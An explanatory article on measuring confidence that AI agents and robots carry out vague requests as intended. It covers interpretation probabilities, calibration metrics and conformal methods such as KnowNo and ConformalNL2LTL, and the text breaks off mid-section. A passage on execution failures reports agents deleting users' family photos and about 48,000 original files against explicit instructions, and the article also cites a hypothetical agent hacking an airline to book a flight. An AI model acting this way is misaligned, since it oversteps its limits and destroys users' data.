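# How confident can we be that an AI system will do what a vague request means?

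## What a confidence figure for a vague request measures

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a calendar. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves a lot unstated, so the agent has to work out what a request means before carrying it out. A figure such as "90% confident" attached to the result may cover whether the agent understood the request, whether it carried it out without mishap, or both. It may also describe this one task or an average over thousands of others.

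### Three kinds of imprecision

The request "clear out the old files in this folder" is ambiguous because "old" could mean superseded, like a contract draft that a later draft replaced, or aged, like a file that nobody has opened for years. Even if the user means aged, the word is vague. A file from 2015 is surely old and one from last week surely isn't, but no date marks the boundary, and a file from fourteen months ago could count as either. The request is also underspecified, because it leaves out whether subfolders count, whether to keep a copy somewhere, and whether colleagues still use the folder.

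The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification. "Bat" is ambiguous but not vague, "is bald" is vague but not ambiguous, and "I am going to visit one of my sisters" is neither, since its meaning is clear but it omits which sister. According to the entry, the lines can be hard to find. A customer who orders filet mignon has not specified cooked or raw, but will complain if it arrives raw in a restaurant and not if it is raw at the butcher's. AI researchers often draw a coarser line. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, groups requests into those with several valid interpretations and those that lack something critical. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes an unclear task from a clear task with an unclear input. For example, "Delete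 everything dated before 2024" is a clear task, but a file with no date is an unclear input.

The labels matter mostly because the remedies differ. One question can often settle an ambiguity. A vague word needs a cutoff, which the user may never have chosen. When information is missing, the user may not have known the task required it.

### Intent as a set of outcomes

Many final states of the folder would satisfy the user, so it makes sense to treat intent as the set of all outcomes the user would accept as what they asked for. The set excludes, for example, an outcome where the agent tidied the folder but emptied the one next to it.

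*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a scoring rule for agents that maintain software systems. Each task has an intended set, the objects the agent should change, and an over-scope set, everything it must leave alone. A program compares the environment before and after the run and checks the changes against both sets.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in four harnesses (the ordinary code that wraps a model and runs its tools). With fully worded requests, the agents finished 77.0% of tasks, and 76.5% while also respecting every restriction. When the researchers left the restrictions out of the request, the agents finished 77.5%, but the share that also respected the restrictions fell to zero. That drop is partly due to the test's design, because the checker held agents to rules that the request did not state.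 A score that counted only finished work would not have shown the drop.

A specification is a precise statement of the task that a machine can check, and it can only approximate the intended set of outcomes. It may be too strict and reject outcomes the user would accept, or too loose and allow outcomes the user would not. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that designers can describe some targets precisely, such as the picture tiles that contain a traffic light, but that the nuances of many other tasks are hard to express mathematically.

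The user may have no settled intent for the system to approximate. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) argue that clarifying words such as "interesting" and "originality" involves more than recovering a meaning already fixed in the user's mind. People discover which distinctions matter to them when they see the word applied, and sometimes change their minds. Defining intent by what the user would accept reduces this problem, since people can often judge a result they could not have described, but does not remove it, because acceptance can depend on what the system shows them first. The spread of meanings can at least be measured. In the paper's formative study, people broadly agreed on which descriptions were more open to interpretation, and their ranking followed the number of interpretations that people gave.

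### Confidence as a sum over readings

With these pieces the figure has a definite form:

confidence(plan) = Σ over readings r of P(r) × P(the plan's outcome is acceptable, given r)

P(r) is the probability that the user means r, given the words and the situation. The other factor covers everything that can go right or wrong when the system carries out the request.

Suppose the agent puts 0.7 on "superseded versions" and 0.3 on "files untouched for years". The first plan deletes superseded versions and nothing else. It works 95% of the time if the user meant that, and never satisfies a user who meant the other thing:

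0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.665

The second plan moves every file that is old in either sense to an archive folder, from which the user can restore it. This is clumsier, so say that the user accepts the result 80% of the time whichever reading they had in mind:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.80

The second plan is less likely to succeed under the most likely reading but more likely to succeed overall. An agent that picked the most likely reading and reported only its confidence in the execution would report 0.95 for a plan whose correct figure is 0.665. The agent could also plan to ask the user. If one question settled the reading and the agent then succeeded 95% of the time either way, the figure would be 0.95, so interrupting the user would add 0.15 over the archive plan.

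The same sum applies to vagueness, where the readings lie along a scale. Suppose the user's cutoff for "old" is equally likely to be anywhere between 12 and 36 months, and the user will forgive an error of up to six months. An agent that deletes everything older than 24 months will satisfy cutoffs from 18 to 30 months, which is half the range. The confidence figure is therefore 0.5 before accounting for execution errors. For underspecification, each possible value of the missing detail counts as a reading.

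The sum depends on how complete its list of readings is. If there is a 10% chance that the user meant something nobody listed, and the archive plan fails in that case, its figure drops from 0.80 to 0.72. The wording of a request also rarely determines the probabilities by itself. Tamkin and colleagues asked people and language models from 2022 to sort sentences into two classes by a feature that the instructions didn't name. The two examples they gave fitted two different features. Most people scored about 50%, as expected when two readings are equally plausible. But when the hidden feature was negation ("may" against "may not"), the human participants scored 100%. People apparently share a sense of which feature stands out, and the models lacked it. An agent that keeps explicit probabilities over the user's goals needs to get such shared expectations from somewhere.

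An agent can understand a request and still fail to execute it properly. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reports a developer's account of an agent whose script deleted 15 years of family photographs because it wrongly treated their folder as empty. No sensible reading of "organize" includes deleting them. In TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a user describes telling an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The agent followed folder links that pointed back to the live files and deleted about 48,000 of them. A better understanding of the request would not have helped much in either case. Both stories rest on the users' own accounts.

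### One task, many tasks, or a model

Even when people have the same formula in mind, their figures can mean different things. A calibrated estimate applies to the task at hand, and is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of all the tasks to which the system gives 80% succeed. An average guarantee is a promise about a stream of tasks, for example that at least 90% of them will come out right. Conformal prediction gives average guarantees by using past labelled cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. A proof establishes that a plan meets a specification, either for certain or with some minimum probability, provided that a mathematical model of the environment is correct.

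Proofs are the strongest of these for execution, but a proof that the agent will delete exactly the superseded versions would raise confidence in the first plan in the example only from 0.665 to 0.70. The remaining 0.30 is the chance that the user meant something else.

A guarantee about the average success rate can mislead someone who makes a vague request. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 800 are plainly worded and succeed 99% of the time. The other 200 are vague. For each of these, the agent has a 60% chance of choosing the right reading and then a 90% chance of carrying it out successfully, so 54% succeed. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90, which makes a 90% guarantee true. A company that runs the agent for all its customers may reasonably care about that average, but someone with a vague request about one folder of photographs cares about the 54% rate.

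### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate for the single task would solve this, if it told the two groups apart. Calibration does not ensure that it does. The property that matters here is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail. Three scores are standard:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.
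- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, and AUROC is how often the correct one carries the higher confidence. A coin flip gives 0.5.

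An agent that states 90% for every one of the 1,000 requests has zero calibration error, because 90% of them succeed. But its AUROC is 0.5, and the user learns nothing about which requests are more likely to fail. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy. A second agent that states 99% for the plain requests and 54% for the vague ones is also calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.90. It also has a better Brier score, about 0.058 compared with 0.090 for the first agent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) splits the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones (the "resolution") and a term fixed by the base rate. For the first agent, the penalty and the credit are both zero.

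The less useful of two agents can have the lower calibration error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two agents that review code. One reports 70% confidence in every case, while the other reports 95% in the cases it gets right and 30% in those it gets wrong. If 70% of cases are right, the first agent's calibration error is zero. The second agent's error is 0.125 if the example is taken literally, because all of its 95% cases succeed and none of its 30% cases do. But the second agent is more useful for choosing which reviews to trust, and it has the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.03 against 0.21.

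*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence a model states in words with the agreement among its repeated answers. The calibration errors were 0.036 and 0.043, with no reliable difference among the signals tested. Agreement, however, had more than double the resolution. The pooled errors come from somewhat different questions for each signal, so their similarity should be interpreted with some caution.

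The property a user needs from a confidence figure depends on the decision. An agent that sends the half of a day's requests it is least confident about to a person for review only needs to rank them well. If the agent is deciding whether to delete a folder, and a mistake would do ten times as much harm as success would do good, the confidence figure itself has to be accurate.

### What testing alone can support

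One could test the agent instead of relying on its own estimates. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% at that confidence takes about 300 such runs, below 0.1% about 3,000, and below 0.01% about 30,000.

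Independence is hard to achieve here. Repeating one request 300 times mostly tests that request, since an agent that misreads "old" once will probably misread it again. In repeated runs by Huang and colleagues, the most successful model succeeded in 24.8% of runs on requests with unclear or missing information. If those runs were independent, it would succeed three times out of three in about 1.5% of settings, but it did so in 11.0%. Success and failure cluster by setting, so ten repeats of each of 30 requests may provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs, which support a failure rate of 10%.

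The tested tasks must also be of the same kind as the future tasks, including in how the instructions are worded. Ji and colleagues kept the environment and the correct action fixed and varied only the instruction, from naming the target in full to using phrases such as "the old one". The agents did much worse when the target was unclear. Across all the wordings, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, by touching the wrong object or by doing more than the task needed. (The paper describes these figures in one place as shares of all runs and in another as shares of only the runs in which the agent acted.) Three hundred runs without a failure on carefully written instructions would therefore be little evidence of how an agent handles vague requests. Results may also not carry over to a different harness. In the *AM-Bench* tests, one change of harness raised one model's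 success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered another's by 8.1.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, propose a measure of the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do and what it did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They distinguish a literal-minded genie, which buys a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup, from one that delivers the right thing but does harm in the process, such as an agent that books a flight by hacking the airline. The coefficient excludes ordinary errors, like fetching the wrong quarter's figures, so it is narrower than one minus the confidence defined above, which counts every unacceptable outcome as a failure.

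Schneier and Raghavan would weight each failure by the harm it causes and test agents in isolated copies of real systems where shortcuts are tempting. They also warn against reading the score alone, since an agent that refused everything or asked the user too many questions would get a perfect score. Schneier still presents the test as a proposal in *AIs as Modern Genies*. Its standard, a reasonable person's reading of the request, also differs a little from whether the user would accept the result. A reasonable person would probably take "old files" to exclude last month's photographs, but a photographer who clears her folder every two weeks would call that reading wrong.

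## A robot that asks which bowl you meant

Conformal prediction can let a user choose an agent's target success rate, rather than only measure its current one. Past cases then determine how readily the agent must ask for help to reach that target. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. They believed their system, KnowNo, was the first to use conformal prediction in a planner built on a language model, and researchers still compare new systems with it.

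The paper's main example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire, and the instruction doesn't specify which bowl the user means. The robot will sometimes pick the wrong one if it always acts on its best guess, but it won't save people much work if it asks about everything.

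### From an instruction to a short list

KnowNo goes through four steps whenever the robot has to choose an action:

1. The language model receives a text with the objects in view, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different candidate actions, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five.
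2. The program labels the options A to E and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. It records the probability that the model gives to each letter.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot shows them to the user, who picks the right one, or stops the robot if none of them is right. If the right answer is "not listed", the user supplies the missing action.

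The letters are there because the probability of a whole sentence shrinks with every word, so an action would look unlikely just because its description was long. When Ren and colleagues used sentence probabilities instead, the robot asked for help in every test with an imprecise number such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% of those tests when it used letters.

### Where the threshold comes from

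A language model's probabilities can be badly off, so a cutoff such as "keep everything above 20%" would guarantee nothing. Conformal prediction computes the cutoff from a calibration set, which here is a set of past scenes where someone has marked the option the user meant.

For each past case, take one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This is the nonconformity score, and it is high when the model did badly. With N past cases and an error budget ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest and go to position

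k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call the score at that position q. For a new request, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose that in nine past cases the model gave the correct option probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.12. The nonconformity scores are 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.88. With an error budget of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.70, so the program keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model now gives 0.52 to the plastic bowl and 0.36 to the metal one, both stay on the list and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.81 and 0.11, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

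If the new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the ten nonconformity scores are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The correct option makes the short list exactly when the new score is no larger than the eighth smallest old score, which means it is among the eight smallest of all ten. The probability of this is 8/10. In general, the probability is k/(N + 1), or possibly higher if scores tie, and rounding k up keeps it at or above 1 − ε.

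This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Suppose a model always gives 0.2 to each of the five options. All the nonconformity scores are then 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2, and every option stays on the list. The guarantee holds because the robot always asks. Ren and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they replaced their usual model, Google's PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B whatever the options were. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

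The size of the calibration set limits how low an error rate we can guarantee without showing the user every option. With nine cases and an allowed error rate of 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores. The robot could then meet the guarantee only by showing the user every option every time.

So far the guarantee covers only the list of options. If the user always answers correctly, it also covers the robot's choice of plan, because whenever the right option is on the list, either it is the only one and the robot picks it, or the robot asks and the user picks it. In terms of the previous section's sum over readings, KnowNo controls how often the robot acts on the wrong reading, averaged over many requests. It doesn't cover the other factor, whether the robot succeeds in carrying out its plan.

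### One calibration set, and tasks with several steps

The 80% in the example is an average over possible next requests and possible sets of nine calibration cases. A company that calibrates its robot once and then sells it has only one such set, so the robot may keep the right option more or less than 80% of the time. For continuous scores, the true rate at which a threshold from nine cases keeps the right option follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution. Its mean is 80%, but about one calibration set in ten gives a rate below 63%.

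A larger calibration set and a safety margin solve this. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the threshold until they could be 99% sure that their particular calibration set was good enough to meet the target. For an 85% target, the simple rule would set the threshold at the 341st smallest of the 400 scores. The stricter rule uses the 357th, which amounts to aiming for 89%. The 99% covers only bad luck in drawing the calibration set, and the 85% is still an average across requests.

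Tasks with several steps need another change. If each of three steps is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 42% of the time. Limiting each step to an error rate of about 8% would keep the total within 25%, but the robot would then ask more often than it has to. The steps also depend on each other, because each action changes the scene the robot faces next.

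KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. Each calibration case is a full sequence of scenes with the correct action for each, and its score is the lowest probability the model gave any of those actions. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.4. KnowNo then sets the threshold from these scores as before. The lowest probability is above the threshold only if all of them are, so the robot can apply the same threshold at each step without knowing what will come later. Each step in a calibration sequence follows only correct steps, which is not a problem because a run with a wrong step already counts as a failure.

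### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues set an 85% target and gave a simulated robot arm three kinds of imprecise instruction for moving coloured blocks and bowls. Some used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Some gave a loose number, such as "a few" for two or three. Others said "next to" when the user had one side in mind. The robot asked for help in 18% of cases with unusual names, 79% with loose numbers and 69% with loose positions. Conformal prediction needs a finite list of options, so "a few" became a choice between definite numbers.

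They then ran two experiments with real robots. In the first, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away. For comparison, they also tested a simpler method, which ranked the options by the model's own probabilities and added them to the list until their combined probability passed a set level. They chose that level so that both methods would plan equally well in simulation.

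| Experiment | Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In both experiments, the plans met the target success rate, but the completed tasks did not. In sorting, they fell just short because the arm failed to pick up an object once in 50 trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks, nine points below the 85% target. Its plans were correct 87% of the time and its movements succeeded about 86% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 75%, close to the observed result. The guarantee held as stated, but a user who expected the robot to finish 85% of tasks would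 have seen it finish fewer.

Asking roughly doubled the success rate in sorting, but the robot asked in 92% of trials and still planned wrongly in 24%. It asked at only 58% of the individual steps, and at the rest it acted on the one option left, which could be wrong. A question also helps only if the right option is on the list. A 75% target allows for both kinds of failure.

The user can get a higher success rate by accepting more questions. In the simulation, lowering the error budget from 25% towards 1% raised both the success rate and how often the robot asked. A better method can achieve the same success rate with fewer questions. In these tests, KnowNo matched the simpler method's share of correct plans while asking for help less often, by 8 percentage points in the sorting trials and 14 in the kitchen trials.

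If the model's probabilities were exactly right, KnowNo would minimise the average length of the list, but it does not minimise the number of questions. A list of two options interrupts the user as much as a list of four. Ren and colleagues leave a method that aims for fewer interruptions to future work.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

Calibration requires someone to know what the users in the calibration set meant. Labelling 400 cases took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. The intent was easy to label because they had generated each instruction from a goal they had already chosen. In a home, the user would have to supply the true intent for hundreds of past requests, and as Holter and colleagues argue, people may only discover what they want when they see the options. Labels from other households would give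 a guarantee about the average household, which may not hold for a household where "near the sink" means on the draining board.

The user must also answer correctly, which the researchers assumed in the experiments. The robot asked questions in 67% of the kitchen trials. If real users picked the wrong option 5% of the time, correct plans there would fall from 87% to about 84%, just below the target.

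The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble those used for calibration, which is probably the hardest condition to meet outside a laboratory. The researchers drew the calibration and test cases from the same templates, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't test how the robot handles a change in requests. A shift in the mix of requests is enough to invalidate the guarantee. In the previous section's example of 1,000 requests, raising the share of vague ones from 20% to 50% would lower the average success rate from 90% to 76.5% with the same agent.

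The calculation also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly. The language model works from a list of objects, and if the list is wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply to the actual scene. In the sorting experiment, the object detector often confused dark items such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the researchers didn't put them in the same trial.

Even when all this holds, the average can hide bad guesses. One of the kitchen instructions was to put the soda in the drawer, and there were two drawers. KnowNo left only the top drawer on its list, so the robot acted without asking. The user happened to mean the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the other drawer, the robot would have put the soda in the wrong one without asking.

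The guarantee does not separately limit such silent errors. In the kitchen trials, 13% of plans were wrong, and the robot acted without asking 33% of the time. If all the wrong plans came from the trials where it didn't ask, 39% of the plans in those trials would have been wrong, and the 85% guarantee would still have held. The true share may be much lower, since some of the 13% may be cases where the user saw the list and stopped the robot before it did any damage. Some systems that translate English into logic bound the error rate among the requests they accept, which is closer to what a user needs here.

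### Robots that look at the scene

KnowNo's language model doesn't take images as input. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) presents AmbResVLM, a system whose model takes both text and images. It lists the objects involved in the task, decides whether the instruction is ambiguous in this scene, and if so writes a question. It then uses the reply to mark the right object in the image for the robot arm. The researchers trained it on a small set of pictures with clear and ambiguous tasks.

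On a real arm, tasks succeeded 97.1% of the time with AmbResVLM, compared with 69.6% for the best alternative that could not take clarification. The alternative also finds objects differently, by looking for whatever resembles the object in the training demonstrations, so the gap does not measure the gain from asking a question alone. A quarter of the trials called for another object of the same kind, such as the yellow cup when the demonstrations used the blue one. With the blue cup still in view, the alternative could not learn that the user wanted the yellow one, and in those trials it scored 0% in two of the three tasks. Without those trials, the averages are 97.2% for AmbResVLM and 89.4% for the alternative. Clarification made the largest difference where the user wanted something the robot could not have guessed, so the size of the overall gain depends on how many such trials the researchers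 included.

AmbResVLM was much worse at deciding when to ask. Half the tasks in the data are ambiguous, so if the same is true of the test portion, a robot that asked about every task would be right to ask 50% of the time and would catch every ambiguous task. In simulated scenes, AmbResVLM was right to ask 52% of the time and caught 97% of the ambiguous tasks. In photographs of real rooms, the figures were 48% and 78%. KnowNo, which Chisari and colleagues gave a correct list of the objects, did about as well, with 49% and 96% in simulation and 47% and 81% in real rooms. So both systems asked about clear tasks almost as often as ambiguous ones, or more often. In the previous section's terms, their discrimination was close to zero. AmbResVLM also outputs only a yes or no on whether the task is ambiguous, so the user can't set a target success rate.

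In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) suspected that the existing test data was too easy. By their count, KnowNo's data had 170 ambiguous household tasks, mostly simple one-step commands with three or four objects in the scene. Their own set has 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks with far more objects. The two tasks in a pair differ only in the detail that makes one ambiguous. For example, one asks for coffee in a ceramic mug and the other for coffee in a mug, in a kitchen that also has a glass mug.

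The ambiguous tasks fall into three types, based on what the robot should do about them. In 42% of the pairs, the answer depends on the user's preference, as with the mug, and the robot should always ask. In 42.5%, common sense settles the matter, such as whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad, and a good robot should rarely ask. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave, where an obvious question is less annoying than a mistake.

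This makes the test harder than one that rewards every question about an ambiguous request. KnowNo, two other conformal methods and two simple baselines all did poorly on it, with models ranging from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to small open ones. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a language model's internal probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. The conformal guarantee still holds with a poor measure, as the useless model above shows, but the robot asks about the wrong things. The models they tested are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

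Some missing information has to be found in the world because the user doesn't have it. "Locate the barrel with the hazardous content" leaves out where the barrels are and how to recognise the hazard, and the user may know neither. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes CLUE, a system built for requests like this. A language model keeps a running list of what has been confirmed, suspected or ruled out. In the barrel task, the four-legged robot went to each object that might be a barrel, ruled out one that wasn't, pulled tarps off the other two and read the signs underneath.

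CLUE succeeded in 13 of 15 real tasks. The robot completed 14 with step-by-step instructions, but only 3 with a version that planned once and never checked its first guess, so looking clearly helped. However, 15 tasks with one run each give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard 95% interval of about 60% to 98%. CLUE provides no guarantee of its own, because the language model determines when it has enough information. Looking also can't always reveal what somebody meant. When a user wanted something to carry a robot outside, CLUE suggested a packing box instead of a cart, and one question would probably have settled it.

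### Putting a price on a question

An error budget treats all failures alike. Putting a drink in the wrong drawer uses up as much of it as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. KnowNo also has no separate way to refuse, although some instructions are impossible or dangerous however clear they are. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, replaces the error budget with a table of costs. A language model judges whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the program picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

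| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholds follow from the table. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous. The average penalty is 5(1 − p) for acting and p for asking, so the robot should act only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the instruction is instead either clear or unsafe, the average penalty is 20(1 − p) for acting and p + 2(1 − p) for asking, so the robot should act only if p is above 18/19, or about 95%. A robot that is 90% sure an instruction is clear should therefore act in the first case but ask in the second, where a mistake carries a larger penalty.

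These thresholds need accurate probabilities, whereas conformal prediction only needs a ranking. Derner asks the model the question ten times and counts the answers, then adds the model's own ratings of how ambiguous, impossible or risky the instruction is. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions converts the counts and ratings into probabilities. The ratings were necessary because the ten answers were usually unanimous. With the count alone, every unanimous verdict of "clear" gets the same probability, so the robot either acts on all of them or asks about all of them. In two of the six model set-ups, it carried out none of the clear instructions.

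On 441 new household instructions, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the model chose directly among acting, asking and refusing. A conformal rule in the style of KnowNo, applied to the same ten answers, averaged 0.40, but CATWAY's lead over it was statistically significant in only two of the six set-ups. On instructions for a factory robot and a delivery robot, for which Derner refitted nothing, both methods averaged 0.05. On smart-home instructions written by other authors, the conformal rule averaged slightly less than CATWAY, 0.11 against 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance. The conformal guarantee no longer applied to these new kinds of instruction, but the rule still did about as well as CATWAY, which is encouraging for its use in practice.

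CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any set-up, and the conformal rule also carried out none. By the 3/n rule, this suggests that each would carry out fewer than about 2% of unsafe instructions of the same kind. CATWAY was also more cautious with clear household instructions, going ahead with 72% of them, compared with 92% for the model choosing directly. The tests took place entirely in text, without a physical robot, and the replies to CATWAY's questions came from a script.

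Derner also chose the penalties, which have yet to be elicited from people who operate real robots. They change the robot's behaviour considerably. If the penalty for every question were doubled, the robot would act on a possibly ambiguous instruction once it was 71% sure the instruction was clear, instead of 83%.

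## Translating instructions into logic with a bounded error rate

KnowNo picks one action at a time from a short list. For longer tasks, engineers often use planners that compute a plan to satisfy a formula in temporal logic. Some of these planners are provably correct, so if the robot plans to do the wrong thing, the formula is usually wrong. Two recent systems use language models to translate a user's words into such a formula and attach a success or error rate to the result.

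### An instruction as a formula

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for when something must be true. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has three main ones: □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and U means "until". Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, give the example "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", which becomes

◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd))

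Each name stands for something that is true or false at a given moment. p_red_box means the robot picks up the red box, storage means it is in the storage area, and pd means it puts down what it is carrying. The sign ∧ means "and". So the robot must at some point pick up the red box and, at that moment or later, put down its load in the storage area.

A misplaced bracket can change the task. "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there" should become ◇(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ □monument_3), which requires the robot to stay once it has arrived. In tests, a language model instead wrote ◇(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ □monument_3, which requires the robot to be at the monument from the beginning, so a robot that starts anywhere else has already failed. Most of the translation errors Sundarsingh and colleagues saw were of this kind.

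KnowNo's solution of keeping a list of candidates is hard to apply to logical formulas. A planner searches for a plan that makes one formula true, and a list that contains the right formula 95% of the time doesn't identify which one to use. (Some planners can weigh several formulas at once, as a later section describes.) There are also infinitely many possible formulas, and a user who can easily choose between two bowls may be unable to choose between the two monument formulas.

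### One symbol at a time

ConformalNL2LTL gets around this by building the formula symbol by symbol, so that each choice is small:

1. The program gives a language model, GPT-4o, the instruction, the robot's possible actions, some rules and examples, and the formula so far. It asks for the next symbol ten times.
2. It discards invalid answers and merges those that mean the same thing. Each symbol's share of the remaining answers serves as the model's confidence in it.
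3. It keeps every symbol whose share reaches a conformal threshold. If only one remains, it adds that symbol to the formula.
4. If several remain, it puts the same question to a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the symbols on both models' lists.
5. If there are still several, the user chooses. If the right symbol isn't there, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

Suppose the program queries the first model five times for the symbol after "◇(" in the red box example. It gets "red box" twice, "red package" once, "green bottle" once and one garbled answer. It drops the garbled answer and counts "red package" as "red box", which gives the red box 75% of the remaining answers and the green bottle 25%. The program goes ahead with the red box if the threshold is 30%, but consults the second model if it is 20%.

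The method sets its threshold using whole formulas, much as KnowNo uses whole tasks, except that it scores each calibration case by the lowest share that either model gave to the correct symbol at any step. With a 99% target, the finished formula matches the one the researchers marked as correct at least 99% of the time on average. This guarantee rests on the same assumptions as KnowNo's, including that the user picks the correct symbol whenever it is offered.

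Such a high target makes the threshold depend heavily on a few cases. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated on 200 instructions, and for a 99% target the conformal rule uses the 199th smallest of the 200 nonconformity scores, so the second-worst case sets the threshold. If the correct symbol were missing from a model's ten answers in two cases, the threshold for keeping a symbol would fall to zero, and every possible symbol would stay on the list.

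### What the 99% counts

The researchers wrote 1,000 delivery and transport instructions with reference formulas. They ran ten rounds of tests, each with 200 instructions for calibration and 20 for testing. These are the results for a 99% target, with and without the second model:

| | With second model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas that matched the reference | 99.24% | 98.2% |
| Steps at which the user chose the symbol | 0.378% | 7.43% |
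| Formulas in which the user chose at least one symbol | 4% | 36.5% |

The user had to step in on 0.378% of steps, or about one in every 265. But a formula has many steps (the red box formula takes 12, counting brackets and an end marker), and the user had to step in on one formula out of 25. Someone giving a robot instructions would notice the rate per formula. The 99.24% also includes the formulas that the user helped with.

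Ten rounds of 20 make 200 test translations, so a success rate of 99.24% means that only one or two were wrong. A true failure rate of about 3% would still be compatible with that. (An average over ten rounds of 20 should also come out in steps of half a percentage point, which 99.24% does not, so the paper's description of the count is not quite complete.)

Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from the second model. At a 95% target, the system with both models got 94.4% of formulas right without asking the user anything. GPT-4o alone, always taking its most frequent answer, got 87.4% on another sample of the same data. But the second model can't help with mistakes that both models make, and the program doesn't consult it when the first model is confidently wrong.

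The guarantee holds only if users always choose the next symbol correctly, and that assumption is harder to defend. Choosing between "red box" and "green bottle" takes no training, but the next symbol is often a bracket or an operator. A user who can reliably say whether □ or ∧ should come next in a half-written formula could probably have written the formula, and the translation is meant to help people who can't.

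### Translating back into English

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a finished formula from any translator and either accepts it or abstains, without asking the user anything. It bases the decision on two signs that the translation may be wrong.

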